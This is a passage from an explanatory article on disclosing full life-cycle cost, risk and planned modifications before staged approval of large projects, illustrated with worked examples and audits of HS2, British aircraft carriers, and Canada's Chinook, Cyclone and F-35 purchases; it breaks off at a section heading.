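# Disclosing full cost and risk before staged approval of large projects

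## How staged approval works and why the timing of disclosure matters

Staged approval means authorising a large project in steps, each with its own decision. Governments use it to build railways and buy warships, and many companies use it to develop products. It lets them avoid committing the whole sum while the design is still rough. But it works only if the people deciding know the project's full cost, its risks, and any changes its sponsors already plan to make. Auditors have found large projects where the people who approved the first step had not seen this information. By the time it came out, finishing the project could cost less than cancelling it.

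The timing of a disclosure matters as well as its contents. The same questions now arise over AI models, whose developers sign contracts for computing capacity that they must pay for whether or not they use it.

### Stages, gates and commitment

A town council that wants to build a swimming pool might first approve money for ground surveys, a design and the excavation. A year later, once it had the surveys and the builders' prices, it would vote on construction. Each block of work is a stage, and each vote is a gate, where the council can let the project continue, change it or stop it. The council is the approving body, a term that also covers any cabinet committee, parliament, regulator, company board or investor that can authorise or refuse the next stage.

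A commitment is a decision or contract that is costly to reverse, and it is sometimes made before the project reaches its next gate. If the mayor signs with a builder during the survey year, the council still holds its second vote but has much less left to decide.

Large organisations give their gates names and entry conditions. At the US Department of Energy, "critical decision 2" approves a project's performance baseline and "critical decision 3" approves the start of construction. The department's 2010 rules required an independent cost estimate at both for projects of $100 million or more, but no analysis of risk, according to GAO's *Assessing the Thoroughness of an Organization's Estimating Guidance*. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for the US Congress.)

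Work on a project can also continue while its plans go through staged review. The managers of High Speed Two (HS2), the railway under construction between London and Birmingham, are rebuilding its budget and timetable in five stages, with a formal review before each new one. Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, notes in *High Speed Two reset* (2026) that construction has continued throughout.

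### What there is to disclose

The full life-cycle cost is everything a project will cost from development through purchase and operation to disposal. For the pool, that means digging and concrete, decades of heating and lifeguards, and eventual demolition. GAO's *Types of Cost Estimates* adds that the total includes money already spent, whichever budget it came from. For aircraft, ships and computer systems, operating and support costs are typically large compared with development and purchase costs, so the purchase price can leave out most of the total.

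Risk is how likely cost, timing or performance is to differ from the estimate, and by how much. Estimators can combine the separate uncertainties to calculate how likely a project is to stay within a given budget. But an estimate can include all of a project's costs while its risk analysis covers only some of them. GAO's *Chapter 12*, on risk analysis, gives the example of the US Coast Guard, which in March 2018 set a cost baseline of $9.8 billion for up to three heavy polar icebreakers. The Navy, its partner, had modelled how costs might vary only for detailed design and construction, which left out about 75 per cent of the life-cycle cost.

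A planned modification is a change to the approved product that the applicant already intends when it asks for approval. It differs from a risk because the applicant knows about it from the start, though it may not know the price. If the pool's sponsors plan to add a diving tank as soon as the shell is up, the council is voting on a different pool from the one they intend to build. Canada's purchase of Chinook military helicopters raised this problem. AFP's *Canada's auditor general blasts military helicopter purchase* (2010) quotes the auditor general as saying that the defence ministry "underestimated and understated" the programme's complexity.

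### A cost that comes out at the second gate

A hypothetical example shows why the timing of disclosure matters. Suppose a project will bring a benefit of 100. The applicant says it will cost 80, so the approving body expects a gain of 20 and approves it. The true cost is 140, with 50 falling in stage one and 90 in stage two. If the approving body had known this, it would have refused the project at the first gate, because the project loses 40.

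Now suppose the true figures are disclosed at the second gate, after the approving body has spent the 50. If it stops, it loses 50. If it continues, it spends another 90, receives 100 and loses 40 overall. Continuing is better by 10, so even complete and accurate disclosure at this stage doesn't change the decision.

Suppose a project has benefit B and its two stages have true costs C₁ and C₂. It should be refused at the first gate if B is less than C₁ + C₂, but should continue at the second if B is more than C₂. A project whose benefit falls between those two figures, here between 90 and 140, should therefore never start, but should continue once stage one is over. The width of that range is C₁, which is a reason to keep first stages cheap. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, treats the initial decision as one of the most important in a project's life because going back later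 is hard, expensive and politically damaging.

Something similar happened with HS2, a real project. Officials judge such schemes by the benefit–cost ratio, which is benefits divided by costs. In the invented project, the ratio is about 0.7 at the first gate and 1.1 at the second. When the government gave notice to proceed with HS2's London to Birmingham section in 2020, the Department for Transport put the ratio at 1.2. The department says the ratio would have been 0.3 to 0.4, which it classes as poor value, if it had known the costs it now expects. Yet the ratio for finishing the line, counted from 2026 onwards, is between 1.5 and 6.4.

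The National Audit Office did not audit these calculations, and much of the upper figure comes from the cost of cancelling, discussed below. The figures are also not evidence that anyone hid anything in 2020. HS2 Ltd, the public body building the line, attributes 34 per cent of the increase to inflation, 32 per cent to underestimation, 23 per cent to inefficient delivery and 11 per cent to necessary works missing from the original plan. Nobody could have disclosed all of that beforehand. The arithmetic at the second gate is the same whether an applicant concealed a cost or failed to foresee it, but a disclosure rule would have helped only if the applicant had concealed it.

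### Why this is not the sunk-cost error

The argument for continuing at the second gate is that the 100 still to gain exceeds the 90 still to pay, regardless of the 50 already spent. "We have spent 50 already, so we can't give up now" sounds similar and leads to the same answer in this case, but it is the sunk-cost error of treating unrecoverable money as a reason to spend more.

A forward-looking decision-maker would still continue if stage one had cost 5 or 500, but would stop if stage two were going to cost 110 instead of 90. Someone committing the sunk cost fallacy would carry on even then, so as not to "waste" the 50 already spent. British Treasury guidance tells departments to count only future costs and benefits.

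The Public Accounts Committee found in 2024 that the total cost of HS2's London to Birmingham section significantly outweighed its benefits, according to its later report *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026). The Department for Transport says that finishing the section is good value. Both can be right, because the committee was judging the whole project and the department only the work that remains. An approving body needs a judgement of the whole project to decide whether to start, and later to hold people to account, but it should decide whether to continue by judging only the remaining work.

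An approving body still has one good reason to stop at the second gate, which is to discourage low first figures. If it always continues, applicants learn that a low first figure helps win approval. If it expects to meet the same applicants again, giving up the 10 here might be worth it to make the next application more honest. Few governments would try this with tens of billions at stake, so the threat is weak.

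### What the power to stop is worth

In a version without concealment, the benefit is again 100 and stage one costs 20. Stage two will cost 30 if the ground under the pool is clay and 150 if it is an old rubbish tip. The two are equally likely, and nobody knows which it is until stage one is done.

If the council commits to everything at the start, it gains 50 in the cheap case and loses 70 in the expensive one, an average loss of 10, so it should refuse. If there is a gate after stage one and the council has real power to stop there, it still gains 50 in the cheap case but loses only the 20 in the expensive one, an average gain of 15. The power to stop is therefore worth 25 and makes the project worth starting, even though the pool itself is the same.

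That value depends on what the council learns between the gates, and it is zero if the council doesn't have the survey result by the second gate. Suppose the surveyors find the rubbish tip and say nothing. The council has full power to stop at the second gate, but it still sees an average stage-two cost of 90 against a benefit of 100, so it continues and again loses an average of 10.

In 2010, Britain's Ministry of Defence gave itself a low-cost way out of this kind. Ministers had decided, on poor information, to fit one of two new aircraft carriers with catapults and arrestor gear so it could fly a longer-range version of the F-35 fighter. The option they chose had reached the deciding committee without any independent check of its costs, according to the National Audit Office's *Carrier Strike* (2011), and officials' estimates for the conversion, £500 million to £800 million, could be wrong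 by as much as half. But the ministry then set up an 18-month study phase, estimated to cost £76 million, before the final investment decision.

The cost of the conversion more than doubled to £2 billion, and in 2012 the defence secretary went back to the earlier plan. The Courier reported in *Cancelled fighter aircraft plans to cost £74m* that the abandoned work had cost about £74 million, which was less than 4 per cent of the £2 billion avoided. It also reported the National Audit Office's finding that the decision to convert had rested on "immature data and flawed assumptions". When the office published *Carrier Strike*, its later report on the change of plan, its head, Amyas Morse, welcomed the prompt reversal.

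### A charge for stopping

Now suppose the council's contract includes a charge of 60 for cancelling at the second gate, and everything else stays the same. In the expensive case, continuing from that point means paying 150 to receive 100, a loss of 50, while stopping means a loss of 60. The council therefore continues with a pool it knows is a mistake, and the average result falls back to a loss of 10.

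| | Stage two costs 30 | Stage two costs 150 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to both stages at the start | gain 50 | loss 70 | loss 10 |
| Gate, free to stop | gain 50 | stop, loss 20 | gain 15 |
| Gate, charge of 60 for stopping | gain 50 | continue, loss 70 | loss 10 |

Smaller exit charges also reduce the project's average value, by half a unit for each unit of charge. A charge of 30 therefore eliminates the whole gain of 15, and at 50 or more, stopping never saves money. An approving body that saw the range of costs but not the exit terms would value this project at plus 15, when its average value is actually minus 10, so it should see the exit terms at the first gate. The extreme case is a non-cancellable commitment, a contract that the buyer must pay in full whether or not it uses the goods.

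The aircraft carriers had such a charge. In mid-2010 the ministry calculated that cancelling both ships would avoid £3.6 billion of spending but leave it owing £2.4 billion under the building contract and an agreement to keep the shipyards in work. Cancelling one would avoid £1.0 billion and leave £0.8 billion owing. The prime minister told the Commons that cancelling the second ship would cost more than building it. Margaret Hodge (2011), chair of the Public Accounts Committee, used the audit to dispute this claim in *Statement from PAC Chair on NAO report on Aircraft Carriers*. The ministry's own figures showed a small saving from cancelling the ship.

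The timing of the cancellation charge made the project harder to stop. Abandoning the ships and their aircraft would have saved £6.3 billion over ten years but cost £2.4 billion more in the first year. The National Audit Office records that the ministry concluded it could not afford to cancel in the short term. A charge can prevent cancellation at an approval stage even when continuing would cost more, if it falls due in a year when the budget cannot cover it.

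The estimated cost of cancelling HS2 is now comparable to the cost of finishing it. In 2023 the Department for Transport put the cancellation cost at around £11 billion. HS2 Ltd now puts it at £33 billion to £58 billion, compared with £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion to finish the railway. The department subtracts the cancellation cost from the cost of finishing before it calculates the benefit-cost ratio. If a project with benefits of 100 would cost 150 to finish and 60 to cancel, this method raises the ratio from 0.7 (100/150) to 1.1 (100/90), even though finishing still costs more than the benefits are worth.

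The method is sound if the cancellation figure is reliable. That figure rests on *HS2 cancellation cost advice* (2026) by Mark Wild, chief executive of HS2 Ltd, the body building the line. HS2 Ltd reports significant uncertainty in the figure, and no cancelled programme of similar size exists to check it against. In *HS2 reset*, the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, nonetheless told Parliament that one reason to continue was that cancelling the line would cost about as much as finishing it.

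### Are early figures worth disclosing?

The main objection to requiring disclosure of the full cost at the first gate is that nobody knows it yet, so the figures would look firmer than they are. Sheila Fraser, the auditor general who criticised the Chinook purchase, partly agreed. She told a parliamentary committee that she doubted whether anyone in 2006 could have estimated all the modifications, and asked whether it would be better to approve the design and requirements first instead of expecting a firm price, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #29 for Public Accounts*. GAO likewise warns that a quick early estimate should never be treated as good enough to budget on.

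The objection holds against a single figure, but an applicant can disclose a range, and a rough one is often enough to decide on. In the hidden-cost example, a range of 110 to 170 would have been enough for a refusal, because even the lowest figure exceeds the benefit of 100. In the uncertain project, the total is either 50 or 170. The council can't tell from those figures whether the pool is worth building, but it can tell that it should buy stage one alone and keep the right to stop, which is close to what Fraser proposed.

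British practice has moved this way. Costs for HS2 and for restoring the Palace of Westminster now appear as ranges. *Restoration and Renewal of Parliament* (BDC Magazine, 2026) quotes the chair of the Public Accounts Committee already complaining of "extremely high figures with very big ranges" for the Palace. He wants the figures reduced before members vote on the second phase in 2030, which gives him about four years to press for it.

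A range can still mislead if both ends come from the same optimistic assumptions, or if, as with the icebreakers, the risk analysis leaves out most of the project's life. HS2's 2020 estimate was £35 billion to £45 billion. On the same price basis, the current estimate is £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion, entirely above the earlier range.

A cost range also doesn't show who would pay if the cost reached the upper figure. The estimate for building Sizewell C, a nuclear power station in Suffolk, runs from £40.5 billion to £47.7 billion. At the upper figure, electricity consumers could pay £9.8 billion more during construction and another £12 billion over the station's 60 years of operation, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026). The private investors would have to put in an extra £30 million.

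## Canada's military helicopters: the 2010 audit

In June 2006 Canada's Department of National Defence asked ministers to approve the purchase of 16 Chinooks, large transport helicopters made by Boeing. It described them as off-the-shelf aircraft, although it already planned substantial modifications. Sheila Fraser, then auditor general, examined this purchase and an earlier one, of 28 Cyclone naval helicopters made by Sikorsky, in "Acquisition of Military Helicopters", chapter 6 of the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Report of the Auditor General of Canada to the House of Commons* (2010). National Defence expected to spend more than $11 billion on the two fleets and their long-term support. (Dollars here are Canadian unless marked otherwise.)

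Fraser's stronger complaint was that ministers gave the project its first approval without hearing about changes the department already had in mind. Much of the press coverage was about runaway costs, a weaker criticism than it looked, since the budget for buying the Chinooks rose by only 14 per cent between the two approvals.

### Preliminary and effective approval

The approving body was the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that authorises large spending. According to the Department of National Defence's *Report on Projects Operating with Treasury Board Approval* for 2014–15, a defence project needed the board's approval if it cost more than $30 million, the most the department could authorise by itself, or if its risk was particularly high. The risk rating could therefore determine whether a smaller project went to the board.

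Both helicopter projects went to the board twice. At preliminary project approval, ministers accept the need for a project and let the department spend money on defining it. The cost estimate for the whole project is still "indicative", meaning good enough for choosing between options but too rough to serve as a budget. The department then works out its requirements in detail and returns for effective project approval, when ministers settle the scope and budget and the government can sign the main contract.

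The Cyclone went to the board in June 2003 and again in November 2004, and the government signed the contract the following month. The Chinook received preliminary approval in June 2006 and effective approval in 2009.

This resembles the cheap first stage and real second gate described earlier, but preliminary approval of the Chinook led to more than design work. The government announced the purchase that same month, and in 2006 Public Works and Government Services Canada, the department that handles federal buying, gave notice that it intended to award the contract to Boeing. By the second gate, Canada had been dealing only with Boeing for about three years.

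### What National Defence knew about the Chinook in 2006

The Chinook F was already in production, but its range was short for Canada's needs. The department wanted larger fuel tanks, an upgraded electrical system and equipment to help the helicopter survive attack.

None of these was among the seven high-level mandatory requirements, which the department acknowledged a basic Chinook could meet. They came from a second list of "rated" requirements, which were desirable but optional. The department then treated them as mandatory in its negotiations with Boeing.

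Fraser found that before National Defence sought preliminary approval, it was already planning significant modifications and knew they would increase the risks to cost and schedule. It did not present this to the Treasury Board. Her staff also found documents that described the purchase to senior officials as off-the-shelf technology with a "low to medium" risk.

At a parliamentary hearing in October 2010, recorded on openparliament.ca, she was more cautious about how much the department understood in 2006, because it took another three years to define its requirements.

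In June 2006 the department knew that it would change the helicopter and had some idea how, but it could not have known the final cost. It could still have told ministers that the aircraft was in production, that the department planned to add fuel, wiring and defensive equipment, and that it had no firm price for the work. Approval on those terms is workable, since regulators of some AI medical devices now approve listed changes in advance. The difficulty of pricing the changes explains why the estimate was bad, but not why the department called the helicopter off-the-shelf.

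Two of the department's boards were supposed to challenge the statement of operational requirements, which sets out what the military needs the aircraft to do. They didn't review or endorse the June 2006 version until October, four months after the project had gone to ministers.

### What the modifications did to the purchase

Boeing's estimate included nearly US$360 million for one-time engineering, which meant designing and certifying changes before building the modified helicopters. Divided among 15 helicopters, that is about US$24 million each. Fraser reported that the Canadian modifications raised the cost per aircraft to 70 per cent above Boeing's first quote, from early 2006. They also lengthened the contract negotiations by more than two years. Canada ordered 15 helicopters instead of 16, and the planned delivery of the first fully capable one slipped from 2008 to 2010 and then to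 2013.

The modified helicopter may well have been the right one to buy. Defence officials told a second hearing in December 2010 that the changes would double its range to about 1,200 kilometres, which matters in a country with few bases in the north (House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts, *Evidence*, 2010). They also said that the United States planned to fit similar defensive equipment to its own Chinooks later, and that installing it during construction was cheaper.

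These are good reasons for modifying the aircraft, but the department could have given them to ministers in 2006, since Canada's size was already known.

In 2008 Canada bought six used Chinooks of an older model from the US Army for the war in Afghanistan, and the air force was flying them there while the new Chinooks were still years away. The committee's chair, Joseph Volpe, asked why an aircraft that was good enough for a war zone was not good enough at home. The chief of the air staff, André Deschamps, replied that the older model would not suit the far north. With a fuller submission in 2006, ministers could have asked the same question about the basic Chinook F and weighed the modified version's extra range against its added cost and delay, though they might still have chosen the modified version.

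Possible competitors also worked from an incomplete description. Public Works used an advance contract award notice, in which the government names the supplier it intends to hire and lets other companies show that they can also meet the requirements. It left the notice open for 30 days instead of the usual 15. One company came forward, and officials eliminated it after scoring it against the seven requirements.

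Boeing was never scored against the criteria. François Guimont, the deputy minister of Public Works, told the committee that Boeing was "the source of the criteria" and had therefore already passed. Fraser disagreed because Boeing could not guarantee delivery by a set date, which was one of the basic requirements.

By 2009 Canada was buying a substantially different helicopter and was willing to pay for its development. Fraser thought it should have published a second notice stating that it would pay, along with the final specifications and the new delivery dates. A company with a promising but unfinished aircraft might have stayed out in 2006 but come forward under the later terms.

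Dan Ross, the official in charge of defence equipment, said the department had carefully considered the European EH101, Sikorsky's H-53 and a transport version of the Cyclone as alternatives. He said none met the minimum requirements for altitude, temperature and lifting power. If he was right, a second notice would still have led to Boeing. Fraser objected that the file did not justify the choice of helicopter and that the government never tested that choice against what it finally bought, though she did not question the choice itself.

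### How large was the overrun?

Exhibit 6.6, a table in the audit, shows the total for the purchase rising from $2.0 billion to $4.9 billion, but the two totals cover different things. Critics could still use them to say that the cost had more than doubled. *CH47 Chinook*, a thread on a Canadian military forum, reproduces the table line by line, and its capital totals match the figures that Fraser's office gave the committee.

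The 2006 total of $2.022 billion covers only capital costs, which are the helicopters, spares, training, buildings, project management and contingency. The 2009 total of $4.886 billion adds $2.573 billion for contracted support over 20 years. Capital costs alone went from $2.022 billion to $2.313 billion, a rise of 14 per cent. (Ross told the committee that it was about 10 per cent, which is a little kind.)

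The 14 per cent increase understates how much the project changed, because the department covered part of the higher cost from its reserve. The allowance for contingency and inflation fell from $430 million to $232 million. Excluding that allowance, capital costs rose 31 per cent, from $1.592 billion to $2.081 billion. Some of this is normal, since contingency money is meant to be spent and three years of inflation would have moved from the allowance into prices anyway. Still, a project can stay close to its approved total while the things it is buying get much more expensive.

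The helicopters themselves went from about $64 million each to $83 million, a rise of 30 per cent.

| Chinook comparison | 2006 | 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase only, against purchase plus support | $2.022 billion | $4.886 billion | up 142% |
| Purchase only | $2.022 billion | $2.313 billion | up 14% |
| Purchase, without contingency and inflation | $1.592 billion | $2.081 billion | up 31% |
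| Each helicopter, without support or spares | $64 million | $83 million | up 30% |
| Purchase plus support, using the public figure for 2006 | $4.7 billion | $4.886 billion | up 4% |

The last line uses the project estimate of $4.7 billion that the Department of National Defence (2006) published when ministers announced the purchase on 28 June 2006. A Government of Canada (2006) summary of that week's announcements gave $2 billion as the price of the helicopters alone. Compared with the $4.7 billion estimate, the total hardly changed, but Canada got one helicopter fewer and the cost per aircraft rose by about 11 per cent.

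The 70 per cent figure is also accurate only as a comparison of the final price of one helicopter with Boeing's first quote, which is how Fraser's report uses it. Army Technology reported "a 70% cost increase" for the modified aircraft. Fraser herself spoke more loosely to the committee than in her report, saying that costs had come in 70 per cent above the original estimate.

Ross explained that companies answer an early enquiry with a bare minimum price. The department then adds contingency and an allowance for items such as self-defence equipment before going to ministers, as openparliament.ca records. So the Treasury Board had never approved a budget at Boeing's first price.

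A rough calculation supports him. If the 70 per cent increase brought the price to $83 million, Boeing first quoted about $49 million, and the $64 million in the 2006 submission was already well above that. The currencies and the items included may differ, so this is weak evidence. But if he is right that the department included money for modifications in its 2006 figure, it had even less reason to describe the aircraft as off-the-shelf.

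### The costs missing from the submission

The support costs are a separate problem from the overrun. In June 2006, three different totals for the Chinook were in use. Ministers publicly announced $4.7 billion, while the Treasury Board submission listed $2.022 billion. National Defence had estimated the long-term total at $6.9 billion when it sought cabinet's approval in principle, according to a paragraph of the audit copied in the forum thread.

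The board with the formal power to approve the project therefore had the smallest of the three figures in its papers, about 29 per cent of the department's own long-term estimate. The document on which it had to decide left out the support costs. The department can hardly be said to have hidden those costs from the board's members, since they also sat in cabinet and had access to press releases.

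Ross defended the early gaps by pointing out that such costs are hard to predict. Nobody knows next week's fuel price, he said, let alone the price in 30 years, and the department had needed more than a year of hard bargaining to agree with Boeing on a cost per flying hour. Those difficulties do apply to setting a contract price, but he also said that the department starts estimating the cost of ownership at the beginning, when it compares options, so it could have given the board a range based on those estimates.

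The second submission, in 2009, included contracted support but still omitted the department's own personnel and operating costs. Ross argued that personnel added no cost, because the size of the regular force was fixed at 70,000 and the crews would come from other work. That is reasonable when calculating how much new money the Treasury must find, but not when calculating full life-cycle cost, because the other work loses those people. If the $6.9 billion estimate was still about right, the board saw roughly 70 per cent of the total cost at its second and final decision.

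The missing support costs would also have been easier for ministers to notice than the missing modifications. A helicopter budget that omits fuel, crews and maintenance is obviously incomplete, and the board could have sent the submission back. But ministers depended on the department to tell them that an "off-the-shelf" helicopter would need US$360 million of engineering.

### The Cyclone's cost was stable but its schedule failed

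The Cyclone was supposed to replace the navy's ageing Sea King helicopters. Sikorsky offered a military version of a civilian helicopter already used to serve offshore oil rigs. The company had to add a folding tail, folding rotors, sensors and a military mission system, then have the modified aircraft certified as safe to fly. National Defence presented the Cyclone as a non-developmental aircraft with off-the-shelf technology, again at low to medium risk. Fraser told the committee that the risk ratings should have been high, because people knew the helicopters would need modifying and decision-makers should have been told how that could affect cost and timing.

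Ross said that the estimated purchase cost rose by less than 2 per cent, from $3.116 billion when the department went to the Treasury Board in June 2003 to $3.174 billion at effective approval in November 2004. Adding long-term support brought the total to $5.52 billion. Jack Harris, an opposition MP, told the committee that the cost had doubled from $2.8 billion to $5.7 billion, but his comparison, like the Chinook one, is flawed because only the second figure includes support.

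The schedule went badly wrong. At the request of the government of the day, the contract required delivery to start within 48 months. Ross told the committee that a naval helicopter typically takes seven to twelve years after the contract is signed, and that airworthiness testing alone takes about three. Unless the work overlapped, that left about a year for everything else. It's hard to see how anyone who compared the deadline with those figures could have called the risk low to medium.

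Ross, who was not in the job in 2004, said officials at the time had thought the risk manageable because both the helicopter and its mission equipment were proven. The main difficulty, which held up the project, was certifying the combination, not folding the tail or fitting the equipment. Combining two proven products can still produce an unproven one, so an approving body learns little about the work of joining them from knowing that each is off-the-shelf.

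Six years after Canada signed the contract, the navy had no Cyclones in service. Harris cited the audit's finding that the first 19 of the 28 would be suitable only for testing, evaluation and training. Canada and Sikorsky had also argued over who should pay for the problems. Guimont said the government had accepted some delays as excusable and had sent a disagreement worth about $100 million to arbitration. It paid separately for more engine and transmission capacity. Ross said the two contract amendments still fitted within the total approved in 2004.

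The fixed price therefore did more to protect the budget than to ensure that the navy got working helicopters on time. A supplier that has promised too much for a fixed sum can deliver late, or deliver an early version that can't yet do the job, and the buyer must wait or start again. An approving body that looks only at the cost estimate will miss this risk.

Fraser also said that National Defence had no funding for more than $1 billion of the Cyclone's maintenance and support. Her report warned that, without more money, the department might have to cut back planned training and operations. A defence official answered that the costs were in the department's investment plan and that he expected no such cuts, but Fraser said that time would tell.

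### The department's defence

Robert Fonberg, the deputy minister of National Defence, took up his post in 2007, after the Chinook received preliminary approval. He accepted all the auditor's recommendations but rejected the suggestion of misconduct. He said nothing in her report showed that anyone had lied, misled others or acted in bad faith. When an MP asked what the consequences would be for breaking the rules, Fonberg said that officials had not broken any laws or exceeded any Treasury Board authority. According to openparliament.ca, he said "Nothing bad happened" because Canada was getting world-class helicopters within the approved funding.

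Fraser did not accuse anyone of deceit either. When an MP asked whether she was implying that officials had deliberately withheld information, she said that auditors don't get into motives. People had obviously thought the purchase would be much easier than it was. Staying out of motives is a fair limit for an audit, but it leaves open whether the label was an honest simplification or a way to get the project moving. The two would call for somewhat different remedies.

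The committee could not settle the matter from the original papers. John Ossowski, who represented the Treasury Board's staff, said he could not hand over cabinet confidences, the secret documents ministers use to make decisions. Members of Parliament therefore had to rely on the auditor's account of what ministers had seen.

Andrew Saxton, a government MP, made the strongest case for the department. He granted that it had worked out some costs late, but said it had disclosed all of them before approval and that both projects would stay within their original funding. Fraser said she wasn't sure she agreed.

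Whether his claim is right depends on which approval he meant. If only effective approval counts, the claim is mostly right about the purchase price and contracted support, but not about personnel and operations. If preliminary approval counts, the claim is wrong. Preliminary approval mattered because the government then announced the Chinook and notified the market based on a description that soon became inaccurate.

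Fonberg's point about approved funding has the same weakness. The projects stayed within the budget set at the second gate, after the department had learned what the modified aircraft would cost. That shows the 2009 estimate was sound, but it doesn't answer Fraser's complaint, which was about 2006.

National Defence also played down its own procedures. Its project approval guide called for senior boards to review each major project, and Fraser found that some required meetings had not taken place. Ross said that the guide was only a guide and that he chaired reviews of 194 projects. Officials intended to amend the guide to allow exceptions. This may have been realistic, but it would have made missing the meetings acceptable without replacing the scrutiny they were meant to provide.

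### The recommendations and the two fleets since

Fraser recommended that approval documents reflect how much development or modification a purchase involves, and that the buying method suit the purchase's complexity. She wanted National Defence to estimate full life-cycle costs from the options stage, before preliminary approval, and to update them at each later step. She also wanted planning for the aircraft's whole life to begin by preliminary approval.

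She also questioned whether the government should choose the cheapest bid that meets a fixed specification when the equipment still needs development. Canada had bought the Cyclone this way. The method works for finished products, she said, but requirements for unfinished ones keep changing after companies have bid. Guimont agreed that his department needed a framework for deciding when to use the method.

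Both departments accepted the recommendations, but early estimates were slow to improve. The Department of National Defence's *Internal Audit of Capital Project Cost Estimation* later reviewed seven estimates from the earliest phase of projects and found that four included no contingency. On the day the 2010 audit came out, CP24's *Auditor General slams feds for botched military chopper deals* reported that critics had begun to ask whether a much larger purchase, of F-35 fighters, had the same faults.

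The Chinook project recovered well once the design was settled. The first new helicopter flew in June 2012 and arrived in Ottawa a year later. The government described the project as on budget and on schedule, which was correct by the 2009 plan, but the aircraft was about five years late by the earliest plan. In spring 2013, officials were still negotiating the terms of 20 years of support with Boeing. By then, Canada had long since committed to the helicopter and had little prospect of switching to another supplier.

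Support remained expensive enough to prompt another audit. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Operating and Maintenance Support for Military Equipment* (2016) covered six types of equipment, including both helicopters. According to a House of Commons committee report, the support contracts for all six came to about $700 million a year.

The Cyclone took longer to finalize. In December 2010, Ross expected a fully mission-ready helicopter in the eighth year of the contract, or about 2012. The Government of Canada's *CH-148 Cyclone procurement project* instead describes a phased introduction in five versions, each building on the last, until the whole fleet reaches the final configuration. Fraser had described the Cyclone as a development programme, and a phased introduction is a sensible way to run one.

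## Canada's F-35 fighters: audits in 2012 and 2025

Canada has twice chosen to replace its ageing CF-18 fighters with the F-35, a stealth aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. In July 2010 the government announced that it would buy 65 F-35s for $9 billion, without a competition. In December 2012, after a critical audit, it published a total cost of $45.8 billion and went back to considering other aircraft. Ten years later it arranged to buy 88 F-35s, and a second audit followed in 2025.

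Almost all of the fivefold increase, from $9 billion to $45.8 billion, came from changes in which costs officials counted and for how many years. The estimated purchase cost hardly changed, from $8.98 billion in 2010 to $8.99 billion in 2012.

### What ministers used and what Parliament got

In *Replacing Canada's Fighter Jets* (2012), Canada's auditor general, Michael Ferguson, compared two of National Defence's cost estimates. The department used a 20-year total of $25.1 billion for the government's own decision in June 2010. In March 2011, it gave Parliament a total of $14.7 billion for the same aircraft and period.

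The lower figure covered the purchase and contracted support. It excluded $4.8 billion for operating costs, $4.7 billion for personnel and $0.9 billion for contingency.

The department was replying to Kevin Page, the parliamentary budget officer, whose office analyses public spending for MPs. His office's *An Estimate of the Fiscal Impact of Canada's Proposed Acquisition* (2011) had put the cost at US$29.3 billion over 30 years. Four months earlier, a Commons committee had demanded the department's life-cycle costs. Page's office believed it had received them in full, according to testimony in the Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *PACP Committee Meeting*.

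National Defence pays for operations out of its yearly budget, and in 2010 it told decision-makers that existing funds would cover them. Ferguson acknowledged that some costs, such as personnel, come with any fighter fleet. That is a fair reason to leave them out when comparing one fighter with another, but it doesn't justify giving Parliament a smaller total than the government was using itself.

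The remaining totals come from National Defence's *Next Generation Fighter Capability Annual Update* (2012), which the department prepared using a costing framework from the accounting firm KPMG. The department produced the $45.8 billion estimate and KPMG reviewed it, though CTV News presented the figure as the result of a KPMG audit.

| Total for 65 aircraft | Source and date | Period | What it covers |
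|---|---|---|---|
| $9.0 billion | Government announcement, July 2010 | Purchase only | Aircraft, first spares and weapons, training, buildings, contingency |
| $14.7 billion | National Defence to Parliament, March 2011 | 20 years | Purchase and contracted support |
| $25.1 billion | National Defence internally, June 2010 | 20 years | The same, plus operations, personnel and support contingency |
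| US$29.3 billion | Parliamentary Budget Officer, March 2011 | 30 years | Aircraft, support, operations, overhaul and upgrades, but no weapons, buildings, contingency or disposal |
| $25.8 billion | National Defence, December 2012 | 20 years | The internal 2010 items, plus development |
| $44.8 billion | National Defence, December 2012 | 42 years | Development through to disposal |
| $45.8 billion | National Defence, December 2012 | 42 years | The same, plus replacements for aircraft lost in accidents |

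### Where the $31 billion came from

The highest figure in 2012 was $31.1 billion more than the one Parliament received in 2011. The two departmental estimates are detailed enough to break down the difference.

| Cause of the difference | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operations, personnel and contingency missing from the first 20 years | 10.4 |
| Operations and personnel in the added years | 10.9 |
| Support, development and disposal in the added years | 8.1 |
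| Replacement aircraft | 1.0 |
| Development costs and revised estimates within the first 20 years | 0.7 |

About a third of the gap comes only from omitted costs and about a quarter only from the longer period. The $10.9 billion results from both, because the 2011 figure excluded operating costs and covered only 20 years. A critic could therefore correctly attribute either a third or two thirds of the gap to omitted costs, depending on which correction came first.

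A new estimate for the original 20 years was only $0.7 billion higher than the department's internal figure from 2010, a difference of less than 3 per cent. National Defence had a usable estimate all along but gave Parliament a different one. The close match is weaker evidence that the estimate was accurate, because both estimates used the same $9 billion purchase budget.

### Choosing the number of years

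The 20-year period began when the first aircraft arrived, so it included several years in which most of the fleet had not yet arrived. The 42-year period runs from the 2010 announcement to the disposal of the last aircraft in 2052, and includes 30 years of service for each one.

In 2011 National Defence gave Page a delivery schedule spread over seven years. On that schedule, the 20-year period contains about 1,045 aircraft-years (an aircraft-year is one aircraft in service for one year), and the full period contains 1,950. The 2012 totals therefore come to about $25 million per aircraft-year for the shorter period and $23 million for the longer one. The $44.8 billion covers nearly twice as much service as the $25.8 billion, at a slightly lower cost per aircraft-year, so the higher total doesn't reflect worse on the F-35.

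An approving body still needs the longer total, because it shows how much later governments will have to pay. Ferguson objected to the 20-year period because the F-35 should last about 8,000 flying hours, or 36 years at Canada's planned rate, and National Defence intended to fly it for at least that long. The American programme office had already supplied support costs for 36 years. Ferguson granted that such long forecasts depend heavily on assumptions about prices and exchange rates. Using the same period for every option, and giving the yearly cost next to the total, would prevent most of the confusion.

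The $25.1 billion figure was incomplete even for the 20 years it covered. It left out upgrades that the department later estimated at more than $1.2 billion, and weapons beyond an initial stock for 45 days of conflict. It also left out replacement aircraft, and Canada might need up to 14 of those over 36 years.

### What the estimators disagreed about

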